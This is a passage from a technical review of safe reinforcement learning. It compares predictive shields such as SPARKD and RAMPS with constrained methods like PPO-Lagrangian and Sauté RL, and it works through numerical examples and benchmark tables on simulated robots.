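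After training on 10,000 steps, SPARKD's model of a hopping robot had an r² of 0.98 for predictions one step ahead, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This fell to 0.81 at five steps and 0.51 at fifty. For a running robot, r² fell from 0.89 at one step to 0.84 at five. All the experiments used a horizon of five steps as a compromise between foresight and accuracy.

### Working backwards from the rule

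SPARKD uses the safety check from SPICE, which is based on weakest preconditions. In program verification, the weakest precondition is the least demanding condition that must hold now for a given condition to hold later. With a linear model, a program can find it by substitution.

Suppose the cart must not be past the wall after two steps, so p₂ ≤ 1. The program replaces p₂ with p₁ + 0.1v₁, and then replaces p₁ with p₀ + 0.1v₀ and v₁ with v₀ + 0.1u₀. The result is a condition on the current state and the next action:

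p₀ + 0.2v₀ + 0.01u₀ ≤ 1

At p₀ = 0.9 and v₀ = 0.8, this requires u₀ ≤ −6, which is far beyond what the brakes can do, so the two-step condition detects the danger that the one-step check missed.

The model's errors require a margin. SPARKD assumes that each coordinate of a one-step prediction is off by at most ε. If the safety rule is c·z ≤ q, the condition for step j becomes

c·(predicted state at step j) ≤ q − Eⱼ

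Eⱼ = ε · (‖c‖₁ + ‖cA‖₁ + … + ‖cAʲ⁻¹‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. There is one term for each step at which an error can occur. The powers of A account for the growth of earlier errors. For example, a small error in the cart's velocity now becomes a larger error in its position later.

All these conditions are linear in the planned actions, so SPARKD can choose the plan by quadratic programming, a fast standard method for minimising a squared distance under linear constraints. It picks the plan whose first action is closest to the one the agent proposed, executes only that action, and plans again at the next step.

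Sometimes no plan satisfies every condition, even though a safe next action exists. This can happen because ε is pessimistic and the margin grows with every step. SPARKD therefore gives each step a slack variable, the amount by which the plan may exceed that step's limit, so that the optimisation always has a solution. It adds a penalty of a million per unit of slack. SPARKD certifies the next action as safe if the first slack variable is zero, even if later ones are not.

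This certificate is weak for the cart because it covers only one step. At p = 0.9 and v = 0.8, with ε = 0.01, the next position of 0.98 is below the tightened limit of 0.99, so the first slack variable is zero and SPARKD certifies the action, although the crash is already unavoidable. The penalty on later slack would still make the cart brake as hard as it can, and a five-step plan would have started braking earlier.

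The optimisation can also leave SPARKD without a certified action. At p = 0.95 and v = 0.8, the next position is 1.03 whatever the agent does, so the first slack variable can't be zero. Ambadkar and colleagues say the method guarantees a solution and strictly enforces the safety of the executed action. It can't do both here, and their algorithm doesn't specify an alternative action.

Obstacles need extra handling because the safe space around a rectangle isn't convex. SPARKD divides this space into convex regions, such as "left of the obstacle" and "above the obstacle", and solves a separate optimisation for each. Every state in a plan must lie in the same region, so a car rounding the obstacle's corner must plan to stay left of the obstacle for all five steps or above it for all five. This excludes some safe plans but keeps the computation small.

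### The barrier condition in RAMPS

RAMPS describes the same kind of check in the language of control theory. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of the state that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. For the cart, h is the distance to the wall, 1 − p. The standard condition for systems that move in discrete steps is

h(next state) ≥ λ · h(current state)

with λ between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. A λ of 0.9 lets the cart use up at most a tenth of its remaining distance per step.

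A one-step CBF has little use for the cart, because an acceleration changes the velocity first and the position only one step later. Control engineers say that the constraint has relative degree 2. RAMPS therefore applies the condition at every step j from the relative degree up to a horizon H:

h(predicted state at step j) ≥ λʲ · h(current state) + Eⱼ

The condition, including the error term Eⱼ, is the same as in SPARKD except for the decay term λʲ · h(current state). Ambadkar and colleagues present the multi-step CBF as the theoretical advance in RAMPS. It goes further than earlier one-step filters, but compared with SPARKD or SPICE, it mainly adds the decay term and a different response when no five-step plan exists.

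For the cart, take ε = 0.01 and a horizon of eight steps, and ignore the decay term for now. The vector c is (1, 0) and cAᵏ is (1, 0.1k), so

E₈ = 0.01 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.2 + … + 1.7) = 0.108

At a velocity of 0.8, the last position that RAMPS allows therefore moves from 0.64 to 0.532. Errors of at most a hundredth of a unit per step have put more than a tenth of the track off limits at this velocity. Some of this margin is unnecessary, because the calculation lets errors build up uncorrected over eight steps, whereas the shield measures the state again after each one.

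The decay term can matter more than the error. With λ = 0.5, the limit barely changes, from 0.532 to 0.530. With λ = 0.9, the condition at the second step is the hardest to satisfy. If g is the current distance to the wall, the cart covers at least 0.15 of it in two steps, and E₂ is 0.021. The condition is then g − 0.15 ≥ 0.81g + 0.021, so g must be at least 0.9, and a cart at that velocity would have to be at position 0.1 or further back. Ambadkar and colleagues found in their experiments that an overly strict λ reduced both safety and reward. This fits the calculation, because the optimisation often has no solution when λ is too strict.

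When no safe five-step plan exists, RAMPS shortens the horizon instead of adding slack, using binary search to find the longest horizon that has a solution. Binary search works here because any plan that is safe for five steps is also safe for four. If even the shortest horizon has no solution, RAMPS switches to a backup policy.

Shortening the horizon avoids needless interventions, but it can hide an approaching crash. Suppose the cart is at 0.68 with a velocity of 0.8, and ignore the error and decay terms. Full braking would bring it to 0.98 after five steps, so a five-step plan exists. But the cart needs a distance of 0.36 to stop from its first state, so it will still be moving after those five steps and will hit the wall. Each step of full braking shortens the longest possible plan by one step, down to two steps. Every check passes until the cart is at 0.94 with a velocity of 0.4, when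 no plan exists and the backup policy can't help. MPS would have rejected the first state, because its simulated run has to end at rest.

Subtracting the error term lowers the five-step limit from 0.70 to 0.64, which happens to be the last position from which the cart can stop. The margin makes up for the short horizon here, so it no longer covers any errors in the model.

### Violations during training

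Ambadkar and colleagues tested SPARKD on five tasks. They counted safety violations over 200,000 training steps for the three smaller tasks and 500,000 for the hopping and running robots, whose safety rules are speed limits. They compared it with SPICE and with three methods that penalize violations instead of blocking them: SauteRL, CUP and P3O.

On the hopping robot, SPARKD had 161 violations and the best penalty method had 620. On the running robot, they had 96 and 271. These are reductions of 74% and 65%, although the text gives "over 70% and 74%". According to the text, SPARKD also had the fewest violations on all five tasks, but on the car-racing task SPICE had none and SPARKD averaged 0.5. On the pendulum, SPARKD had 87 violations, barely fewer than SauteRL's 91.

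SPARKD traded some reward for safety on the cruise-control and car-racing tasks, but its reward was competitive or higher on the other three. The researchers point out that the car-racing comparison is slightly unfair to SPARKD. Each step brings a negative reward and a violation ends the episode, so an agent that crashes early collects fewer penalties.

The table shows total violations during training in a larger test of RAMPS. "Linear" means a model in the original state space, and "Koopman" means a model with learned extra coordinates. Of the two learning algorithms, SAC (soft actor-critic) reuses old experience, while PPO learns only from recent runs.

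| Method | Pendulum | SafeHopper | SafeCheetah | SafeAnt | SafeHumanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SauteRL | 91 ± 22 | 703 ± 78 | 183 ± 25 | 1,221 ± 203 | 319 ± 106 |
| CUP | 184 ± 225 | 673 ± 63 | 122 ± 22 | 1,883 ± 221 | 172 ± 90 |
| P3O | 173 ± 166 | 620 ± 6 | 185 ± 8 | 1,481 ± 446 | 183 ± 45 |
| SPICE, Koopman | 87 ± 8 | 459 ± 105 | 169 ± 70 | Failed | Failed |
| RAMPS, linear, PPO | 69 ± 6 | 193 ± 44 | 7 ± 7 | 162 ± 42 | 137 ± 134 |
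| RAMPS, Koopman, PPO | 53 ± 6 | 172 ± 15 | 26 ± 17 | 111 ± 23 | 154 ± 25 |
| RAMPS, Koopman, SAC | 25 ± 26 | 49 ± 10 | 21 ± 4 | 242 ± 38 | 11 ± 7 |

The clearest result is on SafeAnt, a four-legged robot. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) also reports it, with 111 violations for RAMPS and 1,221 for the best penalty method, a 91% reduction. The abstract gives reductions of over 75%, 87% and 92% on SafeHopper, SafeCheetah and SafeAnt. These are slightly higher than the 72%, 79% and 91% in the paper's table for the Koopman version, though the table gives 94% on SafeCheetah for the linear version.

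The claim about scale rests on SafeHumanoid, whose state has 348 numbers. The result there depends on the learning algorithm. RAMPS had 11 violations with SAC. With PPO, the linear version averaged 137 with a spread of 134, and the Koopman version averaged 154, compared with 172 for CUP. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute the higher counts to PPO, which often becomes unstable when something else changes its actions. That may be right, but the three penalty methods, like PPO, learn only from recent runs, and the table has no penalty method that uses SAC. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement from 172 to 11 comes from the shield.

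The evidence for RAMPS is stronger in a harder version of the task, which limits 21 velocities at once, three for the body's motion and 18 for the joints. RAMPS had 256 violations and reached a reward of about 5,000, while the penalty methods had over 3,000 violations and a reward of about 500.

The comparison with SPICE helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the shield. Both methods in the table use a Koopman model and a horizon of up to five steps, but on SafeHopper SPICE had 459 violations and RAMPS with PPO had 172. SPARKD, which follows SPICE's method but adds slack, had 161, about as good as RAMPS. Many of SPICE's violations may therefore have occurred because it had no good action to take when its optimisation failed. The small effect of the decay term with a moderate λ is consistent with this explanation.

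On SafeCheetah, the linear version of RAMPS had the fewest violations but earned less reward than the Koopman version. The linear model's predictions were worse, so its error bound was larger and the shield intervened more strongly. Across the tasks, the reward curves for RAMPS were competitive with those of the penalty methods and often higher.

The computation stays small because the optimisation has one unknown per action and planned step. The humanoid has 17 actions and a horizon of five steps, which gives 85 unknowns. Its 348 state variables affect only the matrix multiplications, most of which the program can do in advance. The ant had the slowest average time, at 0.40 milliseconds per step. The safety rules are also simple compared with the state. Even the harder humanoid task limits only 21 of the 348 state variables, and a rule that depended on the positions of all the limbs would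 be harder to write as a few linear inequalities.

### What the guarantee covers

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if, at every step, the optimisation has a solution and the model's error is at most ε. A solution keeps the predicted state far enough inside the safe set that an error of at most ε cannot push the real state out, and the same reasoning applies from the next state.

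The experiments met the first condition most of the time. The backup policy acted on fewer than 2% of steps in the walking and running tasks, though that could still mean thousands of steps in a run of 500,000. It never acted on the pendulum or the humanoid, so the optimisation always had a solution, yet both tasks had violations. According to the theorem, those violations must have happened either before the shield was working, for instance while the agent collected its first data, or when the model's error exceeded ε. The violation curves flatten early in training, so many of the violations probably happened before the shield was working.

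How often errors exceed ε depends on how the designer sets ε. The RAMPS paper defines it in one place as the largest error on held-out data, which wasn't used to fit the model, but recommends the 99th percentile in its experiments on design choices. With the 99th percentile, about one step in a hundred has an error larger than ε by construction, even if the agent's behaviour never changes. Most of those steps do no harm because the agent is far from any limit.

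A second theorem bounds the probability δ that a new error exceeds ε. If ε is the q-quantile of N independent held-out errors, then

δ ≤ 1 − q + 1/(2N)^(1/3) + 1/(4 · 2^(1/3) · N^(2/3))

With 10,000 samples and q = 0.99, the bound δ is about 0.047. The probability of staying safe for K steps is at least 1 − Kδ, which is 0.76 for five steps and falls below zero at 22 steps, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an episode of 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing a 90% probability of safety over 1,000 steps would take more than 500 billion samples, because the second term of the bound shrinks slowly as samples are added.

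A better statistical argument needs far less data. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which ranks errors by size. If the next error comes from the same source as the N held-out errors, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it exceeds all of them with probability 1/(N + 1). With N = 10,000, the chance of exceeding the largest held-out error at least once in 1,000 steps is therefore at most about 10%. Two safety rules, 1,000 steps and a 2% chance of failure require an N of about 100,000. Kushwaha and Biron used 2,000 in their experiments, which they acknowledge gives no useful guarantee for episodes of that length.

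Both arguments assume that new errors resemble the held-out ones, but a learning agent keeps changing what it does. More samples don't help if they come from behaviour unlike what the agent does later. In Kushwaha and Biron's tests on a walking robot, every setting of their filter looked safe after 150,000 steps, and the differences appeared only once the robot had learned to move fast. RAMPS retrains its model and recalculates ε as new data comes in, which reduces the problem, but ε still doesn't account for behaviour the agent is trying for the first time.

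In their own experiments, they tested a one-step Koopman CBF filter with a margin for error, using three seeds per task. They report no violations on two tasks that involve balancing a pole on a cart. For the running robot HalfCheetah, they report violations on 82.8% of steps with the filter and 97.9% without it. On the robot Walker, the rate was 37.0% with the filter and 3.3% with a penalty method, which also earned a slightly higher reward. They attribute the difference between tasks to the size of the margin, which was 0.0009 for one of the cart tasks, 0.698 for Walker and 1.782 for HalfCheetah. Feet striking the ground cause sudden jumps in speed that their linear model can't predict.

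That explanation is plausible, but the violation rates Kushwaha and Biron report for the filter don't fit the rest of their results. On the two robots, every other method's violation rate equals its safety cost divided by 1,000. By the same calculation, the filter's costs of 191 and 66 would correspond to violations on about 19% and 7% of steps, unless its episodes were much shorter. On the first cart task, the filter has the same cost, 9.6, as the unfiltered agent, which broke the limit on 23% of steps. They may have measured the filter against a different limit from the other methods. If so, the filter did better on the robots and worse on the carts than they report.

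Their margin is still a useful warning because a designer can calculate it before training. If the margin is large compared with the distance the agent normally keeps from the limit, the filter will often have no valid action. When there is none, Kushwaha and Biron's filter, like SPARKD, relaxes the constraint with slack, and they state that the certificate then no longer holds. They recommend reporting how often this happens alongside the number of violations.

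Violation counts from different experiments are hard to compare. In the tests of SPARKD and RAMPS, a violation ends the episode, so each episode adds at most one to the total, whereas Kushwaha and Biron count every step an agent spends beyond the limit.

### A margin that depends on the data nearby

SPARKD and RAMPS use the same ε everywhere. If ε is large enough to cover the region where the model is least accurate, the shield restricts the agent more than necessary elsewhere. If ε is smaller, the shield may allow unsafe actions in that region. A Gaussian process avoids this by giving each prediction its own uncertainty, which is small near recorded data and large far from it. The shield can then allow more actions where the agent has plenty of experience.

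A recovery shield published in 2026 combines such a model with a backup policy, as in MPS. It lets the agent act only if the backup policy could still bring the system to safety afterward, given the uncertainty of the model's predictions. If the data is too sparse to tell, the shield uses the backup policy.

In one high-dimensional test, this shield kept the system safe by intervening at every step. The backup policy was always in control, so the test did not show whether the agent had learned to act safely. The shield probably intervened this often because recorded states lie far apart in high-dimensional spaces, which keeps the uncertainty high almost everywhere. RAMPS lets its agents act and learn in such spaces, but some violations still occur. Violation counts should be reported with the intervention rate, since a shield can avoid all violations by never letting the agent act.

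## Penalising violations instead of blocking them

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the agent try any action and adds each violation to a running cost. Training then looks for the policy that earns the most reward among those whose expected cost stays under a limit.

### The case for a cost limit

Penalising violations requires no model of the environment. A designer only has to detect that a robot has stepped into a hazard zone, whereas a shield has to predict the step before it happens. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) mainly study shields, but they call this the main advantage of methods without hard guarantees and see high potential for them where unsafe actions do little damage.

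The cost is a second number alongside the reward, so the approach scales about as far as deep reinforcement learning does. It can also express degrees of harm, whereas a shield only sorts actions into allowed and forbidden. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, assigns a humanoid a higher cost the further it rises above a low ceiling, and a walking robot a higher cost the deeper its foot lands in a hazard zone. Because the limit on cost is separate from the reward, the algorithm finds the right weight for the penalty, which a designer would otherwise have to guess.

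Some requirements are about averages. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives the examples of resource consumption and wear, where an occasional excess does no lasting harm. The usual answer to worries about violations during training is that training happens in simulation, where a crash does no damage, and Wagner and colleagues also assume this.

### The multiplier

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost c(s, a) ≥ 0 and a limit d. The problem is to

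maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Lagrangian methods turn this into a problem without a constraint by adding a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the price of one unit of cost:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

The agent picks π to make L large, and an imaginary opponent picks λ to make it small. If π is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent's best choice is λ = 0 and L equals the reward. If π exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. The agent's best choice is therefore the policy within the limit that has the highest reward.

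In practice, algorithms such as PPO-Lagrangian alternate between two small steps. They train the policy for a while on the reward r − λc, and then adjust the price. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_c(π) − d), and the opponent wants to lower L, so the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_c(π) − d))

where η is a step size. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. The algorithm estimates J_c(π) from recent runs.

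### Safe on average

Suppose a robot pays a cost of 1 for every second it spends near a furnace, and the limit is 25 per run. Twenty seconds do no harm, but 250 seconds destroy the motors. Ignore discounting and consider two policies:

- Careful: a long route with 20 seconds of heat on every run and a reward of 60.
- Fast: a short cut with no heat on nine runs out of ten. On the tenth, the robot gets stuck for 250 seconds. The average reward is 100.

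The fast policy has an expected cost of 0.1 × 250 = 25, which meets the limit. The multiplier therefore stays at zero, so the agent compares only rewards and chooses the fast policy, which destroys the robot in one run in ten.

Tightening the limit to 22.5 helps only partly. The fast policy is now over the limit by 2.5, so with η = 0.1 the penalty weight λ rises by 0.25 per update. The agent switches to the careful policy when 100 − 25λ falls below 60 − 20λ, which happens at λ = 8, after about 32 updates. The careful policy is under the limit by 2.5, so λ falls again and the agent switches back. On average, the agent uses each policy half the time and destroys the robot on one run in twenty. If these are the only two policies, this mixture is also the exact solution of the constrained problem, so a better algorithm wouldn't prevent these failures.

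The slow climb and the switching are common problems in practice. PID Lagrangian methods add terms to the update to reduce the oscillation. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues attribute PPO-Lagrangian's failures in their tests, even at a generous risk limit of 0.5, to slow convergence of the multiplier. In both bridge grids and the larger colour-bomb grid, neither PPO-Lagrangian nor CPO converged within a million steps.

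Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, found the averaging problem in an environment where only the starting position was random. A Lagrangian method and CPO both learned to balance a double pendulum within the limit on average cost, but did so by prioritising the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The cost therefore varied widely from run to run.

A designer can instead assign a cost of 1 to any run that destroys the robot, however long it was stuck. The expected cost is then the probability of losing the robot, and a limit of 0.01 rules out the fast policy. But a policy close to this limit destroys the robot in only about one run in a hundred, which gives the algorithm little to learn from. With a limit of zero, the multiplier λ can never fall, because J_c(π) − 0 is never negative. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily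 on λ's initial value. A small value can permit unsafe behaviour, and a large one can make the agent permanently overcautious.

### A budget that runs down

Sauté RL applies the limit to each run instead of the average. It adds the remaining budget z to the state:

z₀ = d

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. Sootla and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments, so the budget simply falls by the cost of each action. The agent receives its normal reward while z ≥ 0 and a penalty of −n at every step once z < 0.

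With a budget of 25, the careful robot never runs out. The fast robot runs out on one run in ten and then spends about 225 more seconds by the furnace, with a penalty of n per second. The penalty averages 22.5n per run. With n = 2 that is 45, more than the fast robot's advantage of 40, so the careful robot scores higher.

If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite expected penalty would stay within the budget with probability 1. Sootla and colleagues prove that as a finite penalty n grows, the best achievable values converge to those of the infinite case. Their method wraps the environment, so it works with almost any learning algorithm. On a pendulum task, the wrapped versions of three algorithms stayed within the budget on every test run, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO sometimes exceeded it. Each test covered five seeds with 100 runs each, for a total of 500. A policy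 that failed on average once in 1,000 runs would pass such a test about 60% of the time, so these results don't confirm the theoretical guarantee of staying within the budget with probability 1.

Putting the budget in the state lets the agent take more risk when it has budget left. When the researchers hid z but kept the penalty, the double-pendulum agent left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task. Sauté RL's budget tracks cost already incurred, whereas the budget in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' exact shield tracks future risk, and the shield blocks any choice that would exceed that budget. Sauté RL blocks nothing, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't address violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), claims that adjusting the starting budget over the course of training can reduce these violations.

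### Benchmark results

Other constrained methods differ in how they update the policy. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls CPO the first general-purpose method with a safety guarantee for each update. CPO searches for the best nearby policy whose estimated cost is within the limit. If none exists, the update only reduces cost. CUP projects each update onto the set of policies whose estimated cost is within the limit. P3O adds a penalty to PPO's objective and increases the penalty's weight when the agent violates the constraint.

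Tomilin and colleagues tested seven constrained methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty (24 settings). They trained ten seeds per setting for 500 million steps each. A method counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward wins the setting.

| Method | Treatment of costs | Wins out of 24 | Safe, easiest level | Safe, hardest level | Safe overall |
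|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores them | 2 | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty in the reward | 1 | 88% | 25% | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjustable multiplier | 2 | 88% | 100% | 96% |
| PPO-PID | Multiplier with extra terms | 1 | 100% | 88% | 79% |
| Sauté PPO | Running budget | 1 | 38% | 12% | 25% |
| P3O | Growing penalty | 8 | 62% | 75% | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Simplified relative of CPO | 6 | 75% | 88% | 83% |
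| CRPO | Alternates between reward and cost | 3 | 75% | 38% | 58% |

No method was best at both earning reward and staying within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 23 settings but rarely earned much reward. P3O earned the highest reward most often but exceeded the limit in more than a quarter of the settings. Adjusting the penalty during training seems worthwhile, since PPOCost's fixed penalty worked on the easy level but mostly failed on the hard one.

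Sauté PPO is meant to control costs in every run, but surprisingly it met the limit on only two kinds of task and otherwise behaved much like PPO. One possible reason is that every action brings the same penalty once the budget is gone, so the agent has no incentive to avoid further costs.

The rankings can change with a single hyperparameter. PPO has a clip parameter that limits how far one update can change the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O on a block-pushing task from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. Using few seeds also makes the results less certain. Averaged over the easiest tasks, the 95% confidence interval extended 40% either side of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five. Several experiments on shields used three to five seeds, including Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' extra three-run comparison with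 CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

The claim that these methods scale also has limits. When the agents had to learn from camera images instead of sensor readings, no method learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks. Plain PPO failed on those tasks too, so the constraint wasn't the only obstacle.

An average below 25 still allows frequent violations. Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and counted the episodes with no violations. Their "safe reward" averages the reward over all episodes but counts any episode with a violation as zero. The table shows two of their seven tasks, with five seeds and 20 million training steps per seed.

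| Method | Navigation: episodes without a violation | Navigation: safe reward | Hopping robot: episodes without a violation | Hopping robot: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 | 58% | 510 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 100% | 880 |
| CUP | 15% | 0.95 | 72% | 1,000 |
| P3O | 64% | −0.02 | 98% | 110 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 100% | 860 |

CPO kept the hopping robot under its speed limit, but on the navigation task it achieved safety by abandoning the goal. Wagner and colleagues explain this with a small example in which a room contains both a reward and a trap. An agent that hasn't yet learned to avoid the trap can reduce violations most quickly by staying out of the room. CPO therefore never raises the probability of entering, and the agent never learns to collect the reward safely. A shield could block the trap while still letting the agent enter the room.

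SB-TRPO, the researchers' own method, requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction, 75% in the main tests. The rest of the update can go towards increasing the reward or learning to avoid the trap. Agents trained with SB-TRPO still broke the rule in about a third of navigation episodes. The researchers attribute this to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, and recommend adding safeguards when the agent is in use.

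Neither benchmark includes a shield, so direct comparisons between blocking and penalising are scarce. Blocking did better than penalising in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' tests on small grids with a known model, and RAMPS had fewer violations than three penalty methods on larger simulated robots.

### What blocking costs the learner

Supporters of penalties can reply that blocking has its own drawback, because an agent learns partly from its mistakes. Whether a shield helps or hurts learning depends on which actions it blocks.

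A shield can speed up learning by removing dead ends. Suppose an agent must walk ten steps along a ledge, and one of its four actions at each step makes it fall. An agent that acts at random stays on the ledge for all ten steps in 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of episodes. With a shield, it stays on in every episode, so it has many more chances to find a reward at the far end. Krasowski and colleagues found that shielded agents converged about as fast as unshielded ones or faster, and performed better early on.

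A shield can slow learning if it blocks useful experience, and a very strict one may rule out the best route. Unsafe states can also teach the agent how the environment behaves, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes may help it generalise. An agent that never encounters a danger learns little about avoiding it, which is consistent with the violations that followed when Carr and colleagues suddenly switched off a shield.

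Post-shielding adds the question of which action should get the credit. If the drone from the earlier example proposes north, flies east and earns a reward of 1, Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this:

- North earned 1.
- East earned 1.
- North earned 1 minus a penalty for needing the shield.
- Both of the last two, as separate experiences.

Crediting east matches what physically happened, but it can cause problems for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the recorded actions came from the current policy. The drone's policy may have given east only a 1% chance.

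When a shield overrides the agent's choice of north, the learner can still reasonably credit the result to north if the shield always responds in the same way. The environment and the shield then form a new MDP, in which "north" means "whatever happens when the agent proposes north". *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a learning algorithm that converges on every MDP therefore also converges with a fixed shield. It converges to the best policy available with that shield, which may be worse than the best policy without one. The credit for north becomes false if someone later removes the shield.

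The argument doesn't cover a shield that keeps changing, such as Heck and colleagues' online shield or RAMPS while it is still updating its model. It also assumes that the agent observes everything the shield's decisions depend on. If a shield tracks where a robot might be and the agent sees only the latest camera image, the same proposed action can have different results for reasons the agent can't see.

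### Drones, lava and an adversary

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes two demonstrations with simulated drones, both using a masked version of PPO. In the first, whose results are averaged over five runs, a drone has to deliver a package while a second drone flies in the same area. The shield treats the second drone as an opponent trying to cause a collision. The learner receives a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a violation, and a small penalty for each step.

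The shielded agent never collided and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar reward, so the shield's lasting benefit here was preventing accidents during training.

The second demonstration is the windy delivery described earlier. With risk thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than it did without a shield or with a threshold of 0. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations.

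The strict shield's detour around the buildings lowered the agent's reward. The unshielded agent earned less because it was an imperfect learner. Like AutoSpec's refinements, a shield can't improve on the best available policy, but it can help an imperfect learner find a better policy than it otherwise would.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields and connects them to standard learning software. They also introduce MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents. It generates the shield's model from the definition of the environment, so the user doesn't have to write one.

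They trained agents in two of these worlds and averaged each result over five runs. On the slippery cliff, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 1 for falling into lava, and slips off course with probability 0.1. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward and would have looked successful from its reward curve alone, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

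In the second world, an opponent patrols the grid and the threshold is 0. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal without getting caught. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low. Shielding helped more here than in the drone demonstration, where the unshielded agent caught up with the shielded one.

Both sets of tests favour shielding because the worlds are small and the shields have accurate models. TempestPy currently lists every state explicitly, and Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that this restricts it to small state spaces. The unshielded agents also did not use a constrained method such as PPO-Lagrangian or P3O, so the results compare shielding only with ordinary penalties in the reward.

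### Masking, replacing or projecting

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, the method behind pre-shielding, with two forms of post-shielding. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, chosen at random in the main tests. Projection swaps it for the closest safe action. They tested all three methods with the same set of safe states, five learning algorithms and ten seeds on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a small drone steady in a vertical plane.

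None of the shielded agents broke the safety rule, but the unshielded ones still broke it after training had converged. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection.

This result raises doubts about the common advice to stay close to the agent's proposal, and about SPARKD, which chooses the plan with the closest first action. The safe action closest to an unsafe proposal usually lies on the edge of the safe set. The researchers observed that this often left few safe actions at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row could give the agent almost no choice. Small numerical errors at the edge could also mean that the optimisation had no solution. Random replacement tends to pick actions further inside the safe set and makes the agent try a wider range of them.

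Masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the drone. It is simple with a short list of actions, though an algorithm such as DQN must also ignore forbidden actions when it estimates the value of the next state. With continuous actions, masking had to approximate the safe set by a box centred in the full range of actions, which can exclude many safe choices. The drone's state has only six numbers, and the method used to check actions takes too much computation in higher dimensions, so the ranking may not hold for a humanoid.

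### Letting the shield set the cost

In Krasowski and colleagues' tests, the clearest improvement came from combining penalties with blocking. Whether the shield replaced or projected unsafe actions, the agent did best when it was penalised for each intervention. It needed the shield less often and earned more reward than the average unshielded agent. Crediting the executed action instead helped with projection but hurt with replacement, especially for PPO. The researchers used a constant penalty and warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning, since an agent can learn to avoid the penalty without completing the task.

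A probabilistic shield can provide a more informative cost because it has already calculated the risk of every action. On the small map used earlier to compute a shield by hand, flying east from cell 2B has a risk of 0.09, while flying north has none. The agent could receive a cost of 0.09 whenever it flies east from there, instead of a cost of 1 in the rare cases when it crashes. It would then learn from every risky move, which addresses the shortage of cost signals that Wagner and colleagues describe.

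The penalty should be the action's excess risk, meaning its risk minus that of the safest action in the same state. Even the safest action from 3B has a risk of 0.1, but the agent was already penalised for that risk when it flew there. If risk is calculated over the full length of a run, the excess risks add up on average to the policy's probability of crashing minus the lowest probability possible from the start. If the start is safe, limiting their expected total to 0.05 therefore limits the probability of crashing to 5%. A constrained method could aim for this limit while a shield with a looser threshold blocks the worst actions.

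This requires a model good enough to compute risks, so it loses the main advantage of penalties. Wagner and colleagues suggest training with penalties and adding safeguards afterwards, which avoids the need for a model during training. But the agent then doesn't train with the safeguards, and an intervention may put it in a situation it hasn't learned to handle.

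## What a guarantee is worth when the model is wrong

A shield's proof applies only to its model. That model can be wrong in several ways, and a fix for one kind of error may not help with another.

The transition probabilities may be wrong. A designer who watches 100 drone flights and counts ten gusts will estimate a 10% chance of a gust, when the true chance might be 15%. More data corrects this kind of error.

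The dynamics may change after training. If gusts are three times as common in winter, a drone trained in summer will have the wrong model in winter, no matter how many summer flights the designer recorded.

Perception may also get the state wrong. Suppose a camera misses one obstacle in 100 and the drone hits every obstacle the camera misses. A shield that limits the collision risk to 0.1% per obstacle then leaves a total risk of about 1.1%, and even a shield that allows no risk leaves 1%. The shield can't detect the error because it applies the right rule to a cell that its model wrongly lists as free. A designer can add the camera's error rate to the model, but then the proof depends on that rate.

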